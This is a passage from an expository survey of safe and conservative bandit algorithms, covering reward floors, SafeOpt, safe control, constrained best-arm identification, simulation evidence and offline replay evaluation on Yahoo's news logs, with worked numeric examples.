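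SEGE exploits by playing the action with the best current estimate, without a bonus. It does so only if the action's lower confidence bound is above the floor and the learner has explored every direction enough, where the amount required grows with $\sqrt t$. The expected regret is at most of order $\sqrt T\log T$. Khezeli and Bitar also point out a computational advantage, since finding the action with the highest lower bound is easy, whereas finding the one with the highest upper bound is intractable in general when there is a continuum of actions.

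If the floor is $1-\alpha$ times $b_0$ and the error probabilities of all rounds add up to at most $\delta$, SEGE also satisfies the cumulative constraint that CLUCB satisfies. An algorithm that satisfies the cumulative constraint can still choose individual actions below the floor.

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, use the same kind of mixture but return to UCB for choosing among safe actions. Their algorithm, SCLUCB, requires every action to earn at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's mean reward. It achieves the same regret rate as SEGE for more general sets of actions. They also show that it needs only on the order of $\log T$ rounds near the baseline, whereas the upper bound proved for SEGE is on the order of $\sqrt T$.

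A floor on the reward is easier to handle than Safe-LUCB's limit because the best action is never worse than the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 and an allowance of 10%, the floor is 0.45, so the best action exceeds it by at least 0.05. Some of the slack is therefore known in advance, which is generally not the case for Safe-LUCB. Moradipari and colleagues also report that a modified SCLUCB achieves regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$ in Safe-LUCB's setting.

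The logarithmic bound has a large constant. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* extends SCLUCB to several cooperating learners and gives an explicit bound on the number of rounds spent near the baseline. For a single learner with two features, $R = 1/2$, an error probability of 0.05 and the baseline and allowance above, this bound exceeds 50 million rounds. Each cautious action in this example is about 97% baseline and 3% random exploration, so the learner gains very little information from it. The true number of rounds may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that a company with 10,000 visitors will ever leave the baseline.

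Cooperation should shorten this wait. In the multi-agent version, all the learners play the same action and then exchange results with their neighbours until each learner has a good estimate of the network's average reward. They repeat the action while they communicate, which adds regret in poorly connected networks. Averaging over $N$ learners divides the noise by $\sqrt N$, and the paper concludes that regret falls by the same factor.

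That conclusion leaves out parts of the ellipsoid's radius that do not shrink with $N$. With two features, 10,000 exchanges and the same noise and error probability, the radius is about 4.5 for one learner and 2.2 for 100, so it shrinks by a factor of about two rather than ten.

The floor also applies to the network's average reward. Suppose a shared action earns 0.9 for one shop and 0.1 for another, and the baseline earns 0.5 for both. The average is still 0.5, so the action is safe by this definition, even though the second shop loses four fifths of its reward.

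### SafeOpt and smooth unknown functions

A linear model is too simple for many machines, whose performance may rise and fall several times as an operator turns a dial. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) assumes only that performance is a smooth function of the setting. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, searches for the best setting without trying any whose performance is below a given threshold.

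The intervals come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the function's value at every setting and how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty is small near settings already measured. SafeOpt starts from a seed set of settings that the operator knows are safe, then expands it using a limit on how steeply the function can change.

Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 10, performance must be at least 0, and turning the dial by one unit changes performance by at most 0.2. The seed is setting 2, where measurements have narrowed the interval to 0.5–0.7. Performance cannot fall from 0.5 to 0 in less than 2.5 units, so every setting up to 4.5 is safe.

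SafeOpt then looks for two kinds of settings within the safe set. Expanders are settings where a good result would prove that more settings are safe. Setting 4.5 is one, because a lower bound of 0.6 there would extend the safe set to 7.5. Maximizers are settings that could still be the best, meaning their upper bound is at least as high as every other safe setting's lower bound. In each round, SafeOpt measures the expander or maximizer with the widest interval.

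With high probability, every setting SafeOpt measures is safe, and it eventually finds one nearly as good as the best it could have reached safely. If performance drops below 0 between settings 6 and 8 and peaks at 9, SafeOpt will never find the peak, but the theorem still holds. Amani and colleagues note that the guarantee of near-optimal performance applies to the setting SafeOpt finally finds and does not bound the regret along the way.

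The main objection is that operators rarely know how smooth the function is. If performance could change by 0.5 per unit instead of 0.2, setting 4.5 might have a performance of −0.75, and SafeOpt would still have treated it as safe. The Gaussian process intervals need a bound too. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, multiply the model's uncertainty by a factor that, for a single unknown function, is

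$$\beta_N = B + \sigma\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_N + 1 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise, $\gamma_N$ is the most that $N$ measurements could reveal about the function, and $B$ is an upper limit on the function's complexity, measured by a mathematical norm. Data can show that $B$ is too low, but cannot prove that it is high enough, since there may always be a sharp dip between two measured settings.

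Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, called this assumption a central obstacle to practical use. They also found that implementations typically replace the theoretical factor with a convenient value, which voids the guarantee. Their alternative algorithm needs no bound on $B$ but still needs the limit on steepness, which an engineer may know from physics. Versions of SafeOpt have nevertheless tuned controllers on real robots, using a controller that already worked as the seed.

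### When doing nothing is not safe

SafeOpt can always go back to its seed setting, but a learner controlling a moving car has no such option because the car's situation changes while the learner is choosing an action. Capone and colleagues consider a car that must keep a safe distance from the one in front when the effect of the pedals on its speed is unknown.

A known function $h$ measures safety. It equals the distance to the car in front minus 1.8 times the speed, and it must never fall below zero. The closer $h$ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. At each instant, the learner calculates a lower confidence bound on the rate at which $h$ would change under each input. If any inputs are certain to meet the requirement, the learner uses the one closest to the driver's or autopilot's input.

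If no input is certain to meet the requirement, the learner picks the one with the highest upper confidence bound on the rate of change of $h$, so it is now optimistic about safety. As with UCB1, the chosen input either works as well as the learner assumed or provides a measurement that corrects the error. Capone and colleagues prove that the number of these measurements is limited. If the learner measures often enough, it finds a safe input before $h$ reaches zero.

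This removes the need for a backup controller, but the learner must still start some way inside the safe region and know the complexity bound $B$, and there must always be an input that meets the requirement with a margin. Measurement speed also limits the method. The main simulations took up to 100,000 measurements a second, and some runs failed at lower rates.

### Naming the best arm under a limit

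Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2022), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, studied how to find the best arm when every play has to be safe. In their example, the learner chooses among drugs and can give each one in different doses. Higher doses do more good but have more side effects, and the learner begins with doses it knows to be safe.

LUCB's stopping rule still works in this setting, because its proof holds for any way of choosing which arms to play. But the limit makes the search longer. Suppose the success rates of two drugs differ by 0.1 at full dose, but the learner can only be sure that a fifth of that dose is safe. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the difference shrinks to 0.02 while the noise stays about the same. By the interval calculation in the introduction, the learner would need about 18,400 patients per drug instead of 738.

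The learner can do better by learning about side effects at the same time and raising the dose as soon as the data allow. It can also drop a drug before finding its highest safe dose, if even an optimistic estimate for that drug is worse than what another drug has already achieved. But it needs a way to try an arm cautiously, which a landing page does not offer.

### Limits on outcomes instead of averages

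All the limits so far apply to averages. Even if Safe-LUCB kept the average drop in demand at exactly 0.5, random variation would still take demand below the power stations' minimum about half the time. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, August 2026) proposed limiting the realized cost, the cost that actually occurs in a round.

In their model, the learner sees a description of each patient and chooses a dose. The side effects are the dose, adjusted by a known response curve, multiplied by a patient-specific average plus noise. Larger doses therefore have more variable results. A dose is safe if the chance of exceeding the limit $\tau$ is at most $\delta$, and a sufficient condition for this is

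$$g(a)\left(m + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right) \le \tau$$

where $a$ is the dose, $g$ is the response curve, $m$ is the patient's average side effect at full dose and $\kappa$ measures the noise.

For example, suppose $m$ is 0.5, $\kappa$ is 0.2, the limit is 0.4 and the response is proportional to the dose. A limit on the mean would permit 80% of the full dose, and about half of such patients would exceed 0.4. Allowing each patient only a 1% chance of exceeding it reduces the dose to 36%, but among 10,000 patients about 100 could still exceed the limit. To be 99% sure that none of them does, the learner would have to reduce the dose to about 26%.

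The algorithm combines the highest plausible side effect with the highest plausible benefit, and its regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations with different limits, it exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limited only the mean.

The regret bound does not depend on $\delta$, but the extra safety still reduces the benefit. Regret compares the learner with an ideal doctor who knows the true effects and obeys the same strict limit, so it does not include the benefit lost by giving 36% of the dose instead of 80%.

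The model also makes learning unusually easy because the noise shrinks in proportion to the dose, so a tiny dose is as informative about a patient's response as a full one. If part of the noise came from the measuring equipment, small doses would again be uninformative, as in the drug comparison above. Dragazis and Pacchiano don't need to start with a known safe treatment because a dose of zero has no side effects in their model, but zero is not a safe dose for a patient who gets worse without treatment.

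### The case for a few small violations

Strict methods can still violate the limit. With probability up to $\delta$, the confidence ellipsoid does not contain the true parameter. Safe-LUCB may then break the limit repeatedly, and the theorem does not bound the size of these violations. An operator may prefer a method that allows some violations but limits their total.

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) proposes a learner that is optimistic about both the reward and the limit. It treats an arm as safe until the data show otherwise, so it needs neither a safe start nor any connection between the arms. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama proved that it plays unsafe arms only a logarithmic number of times. An arm just over the limit takes longer to rule out than one far over it, but each of its violations is smaller.

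The five pages show why this can be attractive. UCB1 behaves like such a learner here, because the page with the highest upper bound is also the most likely to be above the floor of 0.45. By the earlier estimate, it shows the three worse pages to about 900 of the first 10,000 visitors. Each of those visits falls short of the floor by 0.05 clicks, for a total shortfall of 45 clicks, and the regret is about 265. The strict rule has no shortfall, but it never finds the better page and has a regret of 1,000.

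Caution can also stop a learner from finding the safe option. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually has a low cost but occasionally a very high one, while the long route has a fixed, acceptable cost. An existing risk-averse method, which judges routes by the average cost of their worst outcomes, took neither. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the long route's cost and then explored too little to correct the mistake.

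Their own method, ORAC, explores using an upper bound on the reward and a lower bound on this worst-case cost. It gives the cost more weight whenever the cost exceeds the limit. They report that it learned to take the long route. ORAC does not guarantee safety during training, because its low estimate of the cost may be wrong. It is better suited to a simulator, or to a system where exceeding the limit does no lasting damage.

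Whether small violations are acceptable depends on how harm grows beyond the limit. A page that earns 0.44 clicks instead of 0.45 does almost no harm, and a company can sensibly add up such shortfalls. A power line that switches off when its load is slightly too high may black out a town, so the size of the excess doesn't matter. An operator with room to spare can give the learner a stricter limit than the real one, so that small violations of it are harmless. In the price example, aiming for a drop of 0.45 would leave a buffer of 0.05, and the operator would lose 0.05 in every round while the buffer remained.

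## What simulations show

The constants in most safety theorems are too large to be useful for predicting how long a learner will stay cautious. A simulation can give a more realistic figure. Because the experimenter chooses the true means, they can also calculate the regret and the remaining budget exactly after every round, which is impossible in a live test.

### What Conservative UCB loses

Wu and colleagues simulated the five landing pages, with about 4,000 runs for each point on their graphs. For $n$ rounds they set the error probability to $1/n$. In one experiment they used 10,000 rounds and varied the allowance from 0 to 1, and in the other they kept the allowance at 0.1 and varied the number of rounds.

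With an allowance of 0, Conservative UCB always chooses the default and loses 1,000 clicks in 10,000 rounds. With an allowance of 1, the constraint has no effect. Between these extremes, tightening the constraint increased regret, as the theorem predicts. In the second experiment, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB. It did only slightly worse when it had to estimate the default's mean than when it was given it.

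BudgetFirst was much more cautious than Conservative UCB. Even with an allowance of 50%, and ignoring the constant and the logarithm in its formula, BudgetFirst must show the default page to at least 800 visitors before it tries another, whereas Conservative UCB can show a new page to the second visitor.

Unbalanced MOSS, which has to meet the requirement only in the last round, had low regret but broke the constraint early. For 10,000 rounds and a 10% allowance, the tuning formula allows it a regret of 143 against the default and 280 against each alternative, again ignoring constants, so it can explore from the start. Both graphs plot average regret, so a manager who looked only at them might choose a method that fails Zonlex's requirement.

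Conservative UCB's losses depend heavily on the formula for its intervals. Wu and colleagues also give a more refined formula than the one used for the earlier estimates, and report that it works better in practice. After $s$ plays, the squared width of the refined intervals contains $\ln\ln s$ where the simple formula has $\ln s$. With four alternatives and an error probability of 1 in 10,000, the better page's lower bound rises above zero after 48 plays with the refined formula, compared with 142 with the simple one.

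If every average stays at its true mean, Conservative UCB last chooses the default at about visitor 4,400 with the refined formula, instead of about visitor 15,100. It then loses about 500 clicks in 10,000 rounds, compared with 180 for UCB with the same intervals. Even with the refined formula, the theorem's bound is about 6,500 clicks, more than three times the largest possible loss.

By the same estimate, Conservative UCB falls about 440 clicks behind UCB over a million rounds, compared with 330 over 10,000 rounds. The difference per round shrinks from 0.033 clicks to 0.0004. A graph of regret per round would therefore show the two methods converging, even though the total difference keeps growing. Such a graph is useful for judging how well the learner eventually performs, but it cannot show whether the total number of clicks lost to safety stops growing.

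### How often ordinary UCB breaks the constraint

Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 actions, each with four features. They drew the features and the unknown weights from normal distributions so that every action had a positive mean reward. The baseline was the tenth-best action. In 1,000 runs, they counted how many of the first 1,000 rounds ended with the total reward below the requirement. Linear UCB fell below it in a significant number of these rounds, especially when the allowance was small, while CLUCB did not in any of them.

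CLUCB follows the baseline at first, so its regret per round starts out constant. This regret is much lower than linear UCB's in the first rounds, because linear UCB tries some very poor actions. Linear UCB later does better, but over 40,000 rounds CLUCB's regret per round approaches the same level, and sooner when the allowance is larger.

The theorem allows for a much longer wait. In a typical draw, the baseline earns about 3.3 and the best action about 2 more. With an allowance of 10%, the theorem's upper bound is about 2.4 million baseline rounds, 60 times the length of the simulation. The bound is correct but too loose to help much in predicting when CLUCB will start to explore.

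These simulated problems are easier than Zonlex's in one respect, their lower relative noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, about a third of the baseline's typical reward, whereas clicks on Zonlex's default page have a standard deviation as large as their mean. Zonlex would therefore need many more rounds to detect the same percentage difference between two pages.

The unconstrained learner can end up with more despite its early violations. In several simulations by Garcelon and colleagues, the true budgets of UCB and linear UCB fell below zero early on. But in a test with joke ratings, linear UCB later built up the largest budget of all the methods because it found the best jokes before the others did. A company that can survive the early deficit would be better off without the constraint.

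Counting violations is just as useful when the limit applies to each round. For example, one method in Dragazis and Pacchiano's simulations limited only the mean side effect, and its average regret would not have shown how often it exceeded the per-round limit.

### How much of the caution is unnecessary

A learner may return to the default because its budget is too low or because it cannot prove that the budget is high enough. Garcelon and colleagues separated these reasons with an oracle, a version of Conservative UCB that checks the true budget. A real learner could not do this because the true means are unknown. The oracle's regret was almost the same as UCB's, while Conservative UCB's was much higher. The constraint itself therefore added very little regret, and nearly all the increase came from uncertainty about the budget.

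In the five-page example, one visit to each alternative adds 0.15 clicks to the budget for the better page and subtracts 0.05 for each of the three worse ones, so the four visits break even. UCB soon favours the better page, and the budget grows. If the budget were known, the learner would hardly ever need the default after the first few rounds. But with the refined intervals, Conservative UCB is estimated to show the default to about 3,400 visitors.

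Garcelon and colleagues then tested how much of this loss they could recover with their two changes: estimating the budget from received rewards and choosing the safe arm with the highest upper bound. They generated 70 problems, each with ten arms that gave rewards of 0 or 1 and had means between 0.25 and 0.75. The baseline was the fourth-best arm, and the allowance was 5%. They ran each method 40 times on every problem, with a million rounds per run.

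They reported detailed results for the problem on which their method had the smallest advantage over Conservative UCB:

| Change to Conservative UCB | Reduction in regret |
|---|---|
| New budget estimate only | 43% |
| New choice of safe arm only | 12% |
| Both | More than 51% |

The advantage was larger on the average problem. Choosing the safe arm with the highest lower bound, as Wu and colleagues had suggested, was much less effective than choosing the one with the highest upper bound. The theorems do not predict these gains, so the simulation is more informative than the proofs here.

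Which of the two changes matters more depends on the problem. In a linear test with 30 actions and 100 features, the new choice of safe action accounted for the whole 38% improvement on the least favourable problem. It also did better than the oracle, which still had to return to the baseline whenever linear UCB selected an unsafe action. The new budget estimate made no significant difference on that problem, though it helped on average over all 70 linear problems.

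In a similar linear test with the third-best action as the baseline, the learner spent about 39% of the first 5,000 rounds on safe actions that were neither the baseline nor the action linear UCB ranked highest. CLUCB would have repeated the baseline in all of those rounds.

Garcelon and colleagues also varied the time between checkpoints, in runs of 20,000 rounds. The learner's regret came closer to UCB's as the checkpoints got further apart. Some difference remained even with a single checkpoint at the end, because the learner still used pessimistic estimates to decide whether it could reach the target.

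### Whether Safe-LUCB needs its random phase

Safe-LUCB begins with random play so that it can learn which actions are safe. Amani and colleagues tested this phase on a problem with two features and 100,000 rounds. Their theorem required 1,054 random rounds, after which the learner could prove that the best action was safe. A version without the random phase still could not prove this at round 50,000.

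The best action was well within the constraint, which required a certain quantity to be at most 0.9. For the best action, that quantity was about −2.26. The learner without a random phase kept choosing the most promising actions from its small safe set, which presumably revealed too little about the other actions. Random play lost about 0.94 per round, or 1,000 in total, so it is worthwhile if it reduces losses by more than about 0.01 per round over the whole run.

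Amani and colleagues chose this problem to illustrate the danger, so it does not show how common the danger is. In the one-dimensional price example, a long random phase would mostly be wasted, because the learner keeps learning about the limit anyway.

A second experiment tested the heuristic version of Safe-LUCB, which can end the random phase early. It used 20 generated problems, each with four features and 15 actions, five of which the learner knew to be safe at the start. The heuristic did much better than a version that assumed no slack, and came close to one that knew the true slack.

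However, every problem in this test had some slack for the heuristic to find. The tested algorithms also differed slightly from the ones in the main theorems. Finding the optimistic action exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so Amani and colleagues replaced the confidence ellipsoid with a larger region that is easier to search. With four features, this doubles the radius in the formula, which makes the learner more cautious than the original theory requires.

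### Failures too rare to appear

All these methods may break their constraint with some small probability. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, an experimenter needs about three times as many runs as the average number of runs per failure. If failures happen in one run out of 1,000, that means about 3,000 runs. The following table applies this rule to the four papers:

| Simulation | Runs in each average | Failure rate the guarantee permits | Rarest failure likely to appear |
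|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 10,000 rounds | About 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Kazerouni and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
| Garcelon and colleagues, one problem | 40 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 14 |
| Amani and colleagues, 20 problems | 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 7 |

None of these averages covers enough runs to check the guarantee. Even if CLUCB has no violations in 1,000 runs, this shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, three times the guaranteed limit of 0.1%. The theorem is better evidence for the 0.1% limit, if its assumptions hold.

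Garcelon and colleagues did 2,800 runs in total across 70 problems, which would be enough to detect a failure rate of 1%. But they plotted budgets averaged over runs, which can hide a failure. If 39 runs have a budget of 10 clicks and one has a budget of −100, the average is still 7.25. A graph of the lowest budget in any run would show the failure.

It is also hard to tell from average regret how likely very large regret is. Fan and Glynn give a formula for the typical spread of regret when rewards are normal with a variance of 1. For two arms whose mean rewards differ by 0.1, regret after 10,000 rounds has a mean of about 184 and a standard deviation of about 86. A regret above 900 is therefore more than eight standard deviations above the mean. If regret followed a normal distribution even that far from the mean, the probability would be less than one in a million billion. Their tail theorem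 suggests a probability nearer one in 1,000, although the true figure could differ from this by a sizeable factor.

Wu and colleagues had so many runs that their error bars were too small to see on the graph. Such small error bars show that the average is accurate, but they give little information about the worst runs. A company that runs the algorithm only once could get a result worse than the average.

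Wrong assumptions can also be hard to detect from average regret. By the earlier estimate, if the true variance were twice what KL-UCB assumes, the runs stuck on the wrong arm would raise the average regret after 10,000 rounds by only about 5%. On a graph, that could be mistaken for a minor difference between two versions of an algorithm.

An experimenter can study such runs without waiting for them to happen. In the earlier example with KL-UCB and two pages, the probability that 13 visitors in a row ignore the better page is about 7 in a million, so ordinary simulation would produce this about once in 150,000 runs. The experimenter can instead start a run with 13 misses, record the loss, and multiply it by the probability of that start. A more general method, importance sampling, draws rewards from a less favourable distribution and weights each run by how likely its rewards were under the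 real one. Fan and Glynn's proof relies on the same kind of reweighting.

### Simulated rewards that fit the model

The joke test by Garcelon and colleagues comes closest to using real data. They kept 40 of the 100 jokes in the Jester data set, and the 19,181 of its 73,421 raters who had rated all 40. They described each joke by 35 features estimated from the ratings. For each of 100 randomly chosen people, the learner had 100,000 rounds to find the joke that person liked best. Its baseline was the person's tenth-best joke, and it could give up at most 1% of the baseline's reward. Their new method had less than half of CLUCB's regret.

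The jokes and ratings are real, but the learner's rewards came from the fitted linear model plus normally distributed noise, so the assumption that rewards are linear in the features was guaranteed to hold. The simulated person's tastes also stayed fixed, even though they heard each joke 2,500 times on average. The simulation shows that the method can cope with realistic differences between jokes, but it didn't test changing tastes or a wrong model.

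The other simulations have the same limitation. Kazerouni and colleagues drew independent noise from a normal distribution and kept the weights fixed throughout each run. The confidence ellipsoid is designed for such data, so CLUCB's perfect record doesn't show how the algorithm would perform on a website where visitors arrive in batches or click rates change over the year.

A simulation can also break the assumptions on purpose, as Fan and Glynn did with correlated rewards and Capone and colleagues did with slower measurements. For Zonlex, a useful test would make a good page stop working halfway through a run and count how many visitors still see it. But the experimenter has to think of each problem in advance, and a live website may have others.

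## What recorded data and physical trials show

A live test would show how a learner performs with real people or machines, but it is expensive and exposes people to the learner's mistakes. Websites keep records of what they showed each visitor and whether the visitor clicked, and under certain conditions a researcher can test a new learner on those records instead.

### Replaying a log

A log contains each visitor's response to only one page, so if the new learner would have chosen a different page, the log doesn't show whether the visitor would have clicked. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, handled this with a method called replay, which goes through the log in order and gets the learner's choice for each visitor. If the choice matches the logged one, the learner receives the recorded reward and updates its estimates.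 Otherwise, replay skips the visitor and the learner's estimates stay the same.

This works if the website originally picked among its $K$ options at random, with equal probability. The logged choice then matches the learner's with probability $1/K$, regardless of what the learner chooses, who the visitor is, or what they would have clicked. The remaining visitors are therefore a fair sample of all visitors. Li and colleagues proved that, if visitors are independent and their habits do not change, every possible history of the learner is exactly as likely in replay as in live use.

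Replaying $T$ rounds takes $KT$ logged visitors on average. For one run of 10,000 rounds on the five landing pages, the company needs about 50,000 visitors who saw random pages. Random pages earn 0.46 clicks per visitor and the default earns 0.5, so the company loses about 2,000 clicks while collecting the log. It can reuse the log to compare any number of learners, but it has to run the incautious random-page experiment first. It can't use its old records instead because they contain clicks only on the default page.

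A single replay can also mislead. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two arms, one whose reward is always 1 and one whose reward is always 0. The learner picks an arm based on a random trait of the first visitor and never switches. Its average reward across runs is 0.5, but each run gives either 0 or 1, however long the log is, so estimating the average requires repeated runs.

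Li and colleagues found much steadier results for standard learners when they replayed each one 100 times on random halves of a log of over four million visits. The standard deviation of the click rate was 1.1% of its mean for linear UCB and 2.4% for ε-greedy, which plays a random arm with a fixed probability and otherwise the arm with the best estimate. But a failure that occurs in fewer than about one run in 150 would probably not appear in 100 runs.

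### Linear UCB on Yahoo's front page

In 2009, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page featured one story from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. For a randomly chosen share of visits that May, Yahoo picked the story at random. Li and colleagues tuned each learner on one day of these visits, about 4.7 million, then replayed it once on about 36 million such visits from a later week. If the pool held about 20 articles, as it did in a log from that November, replay would have kept about 1.8 million of the 36 million visits.

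Six numbers described each visitor. Five measured how closely the visitor's tastes matched each of five groups, and the sixth was a constant. One version of linear UCB learned separate weights for every article. Another added weights that all articles shared, so a click on one article also gave information about the others.

Li and colleagues imagined splitting Yahoo's traffic into two groups. The learner explores in a small learning group. Everyone else is in the deployment group and sees the article with the highest estimated click rate so far, without any bonus. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random articles. In the 1% columns, the learner had only 1% of the data to learn from.

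| Learner | Deployment, all data | Learning, all data | Deployment, 1% | Learning, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no features | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 | 1.139 |
| UCB, no features | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 | 1.220 |
| ε-greedy, separate weights | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 | 1.183 |
| Linear UCB, separate weights | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 | 1.197 |
| ε-greedy, shared weights added | 1.739 | 1.521 | 1.342 | 1.200 |
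| Linear UCB, shared weights added | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 | 1.446 |

The paper's main result is a 12.5% gain, from 1.596 to 1.795. Most of that gain came from using features of the visitor, since ε-greedy with the same features gained 10.8%. Without features, UCB did no better than ε-greedy in the deployment group.

Confidence bounds made a much larger difference in the learning group. With separate weights and all the data, linear UCB got 26% more clicks there than ε-greedy. ε-greedy explores by choosing articles at random, so it is as likely to show one that has already proved dull as one with little data, whereas linear UCB concentrates on articles that might still turn out to be good. This comparison is more relevant to safety because users in the learning group are the ones who see the poor articles shown during exploration.

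The intervals behind these results carry no useful guarantee, however. For UCB without features, the half-width was $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ plays, with $\alpha$ tuned to get more clicks. Since the formula has no $\ln t$, the bonus of a neglected article never grows, and the learner can abandon a good article for as long as it stays in the pool. For linear UCB, the theoretical value is

$$\alpha = 1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}$$

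which is about 2.4 for an error probability $\delta$ of 0.05. The 100 repeated replays used $\alpha=1$, which the formula gives only for $\delta=2$, an impossible probability. Narrow intervals can be good for clicks, but a company could not use their lower ends to check whether it can afford a risk.

### What replay leaves out

Everyone in the Yahoo log saw randomly chosen articles, not ones picked by linear UCB. This was more exploration than any of the learners would have done. Always showing the article with the most clicks in hindsight would have given 1.615 times the log's click rate, so the people in the log clicked about 38% less often than they might have. Replay does not include this loss in any learner's score.

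The results also average over a whole week, which hides losses in the first hours. Replay could measure these losses because it reproduces the learner's whole history, not only its final score. With several logs, an experimenter could calculate the lowest running total in each run and count how often a learner broke Zonlex's requirement. A replay like this would be a natural next step for Conservative UCB, which Wu and colleagues tested in simulations.

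Replay treats visits as independent, but the same people come back. People become less likely to click on an article they keep seeing, and this happens more when a learner mostly shows one article than when articles are chosen at random. Li and colleagues corrected for this by counting consecutive views of one article by one person as a single visit. After the correction, replay closely matched the live click rates of a fixed policy on each of ten days in November 2009. Replay still cannot show how many people would stop visiting after a run of bad recommendations.

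They also compared replay with live traffic for three learners related to ε-greedy. For each learner, they divided its click rate in replay by its live click rate on the same day. If replay is fair to two learners, their ratios should be equal, and a line fitted to the daily pairs of ratios should have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.019 for two simple learners over 16 days in 2009, and 1.113 for a simple learner and a personalised one over 18 days in 2010.

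Li and colleagues concluded that replay ranks learners reliably, and attributed the differences to editorial rules and technical delays. But an 11% discrepancy between a personalised learner and a simple one is nearly as large as linear UCB's 12.5% gain. Linear UCB was not one of the three learners compared live, so the size of its advantage on the real page remains uncertain. Yahoo later released a log from ten days in October 2011, which *TS-UCB* (2020) used to compare newer learners with greedy and UCB methods.

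### A greedy learner on hundreds of data sets

One website's log cannot show which learner does best in general. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) compared learners on 533 data sets originally made for classification. Most pair a description with a correct label, such as a patient's measurements with a diagnosis. The labels became the arms. The learner saw the description, picked a label and found out only how good that choice was. Since the experimenters knew the correct labels, they could score every choice without discarding any examples.

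The optimistic learner, RegCB, extends linear UCB to other regression models. It considers all models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and takes the action with the lowest loss that any of them predicts. The greedy learner takes the action with the lowest predicted loss under the current model and never explores on purpose.

RegCB did best overall, but the greedy learner came close. On 330 data sets that Bietti and colleagues had not used for tuning, RegCB's significant wins over the greedy learner outnumbered its significant losses by only seven. The greedy learner's significant wins over ε-greedy outnumbered its significant losses by 54.

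The comparison depends on seemingly minor details such as how losses are coded. In those figures, a right answer had a loss of −1 and a wrong one a loss of 0. When Bietti and colleagues used 0 and 1 instead, RegCB's lead over the greedy learner grew from seven data sets to 64. When they tuned every method separately for each data set, Cover-NU, which spreads its choices over several promising policies, performed best. It led the greedy learner by 93 data sets with the −1/0 coding and by 150 with the 0/1 coding.

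The greedy learner did best on easy data sets, where a classifier that sees all the answers makes few mistakes. On small data sets, both the greedy learner and RegCB could struggle to find a good policy. Bietti and colleagues also shuffled the examples, so nothing changed over time, and a wrong label in their experiment harmed nobody. They scored each learner by its average loss over all examples, so the timing of its mistakes did not affect its score, even if most came at the start.

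RegCB and the greedy learner choose randomly only to break ties, so their logs are unsuitable for replay. A company that wants to use its logs to test a replacement would have to keep showing random pages to some visitors, rather than give all its traffic to such a learner.

### When varied people supply the exploration

On the landing pages, a greedy learner, which never explores, can abandon the best page after an unlucky result with one visitor. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) showed that differences between people can prevent this, which can help explain why a learner that never explores does so well.

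Suppose that half of all patients have a trait $x=1$ and the rest have $x=-1$. Drug A changes their health by $0.5x$ on average, and drug B by $-0.5x$. A few unlucky results have swapped the learner's estimates of the two weights on $x$, so it gives B to patients with $x=1$ and A to those with $x=-1$. Both groups get worse by 0.5 on average. But a loss of 0.5 from drug A at $x=-1$ is evidence that A's weight is 0.5, and B's results correct the estimate of B's weight in the same way. The learner corrects its estimates without giving any patient a drug that it expects to be worse.

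The general condition is called covariate diversity. If $X$ is the feature vector of a random person, there must be a positive number $\lambda_0$ such that, for every direction $u$, the matrix

$$\mathbb{E}\left[XX^\top\,\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u\ge 0\}\right]$$

has no eigenvalue below $\lambda_0$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for people on one side of a plane through the origin and 0 for the others. In words, if any such plane divides the population in two, the people on each side must still vary in every direction.

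With two arms, a greedy learner always divides people in this way, giving the first arm to those for whom $x^\top(\hat\beta_1-\hat\beta_2)$ is positive, where $\hat\beta_1$ and $\hat\beta_2$ are the estimated weights of the arms. However wrong the estimates are, each arm gets at least a share $\lambda_0/x_{\max}^2$ of the people, where $x_{\max}$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. In the example of the two drugs, the share is one half. The information about every weight therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under a further mild condition on how many people are close to the dividing line, regret grows only like $\log T$, the best possible rate.

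The condition fails when the model includes a constant term, which it needs if a drug can be better or worse for everybody. A greedy learner then never chooses a drug that looks worse for every patient, so it gets no new data that could correct its estimate of that drug. Li and colleagues used features for Yahoo's visitors that include such a constant, so this theorem would not cover a greedy learner there.

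Having only two arms is also essential. If the learner estimates the weights of three drugs as −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the middle drug won't look best for any patient, so the learner will never try it and find out if its true weight is 1.

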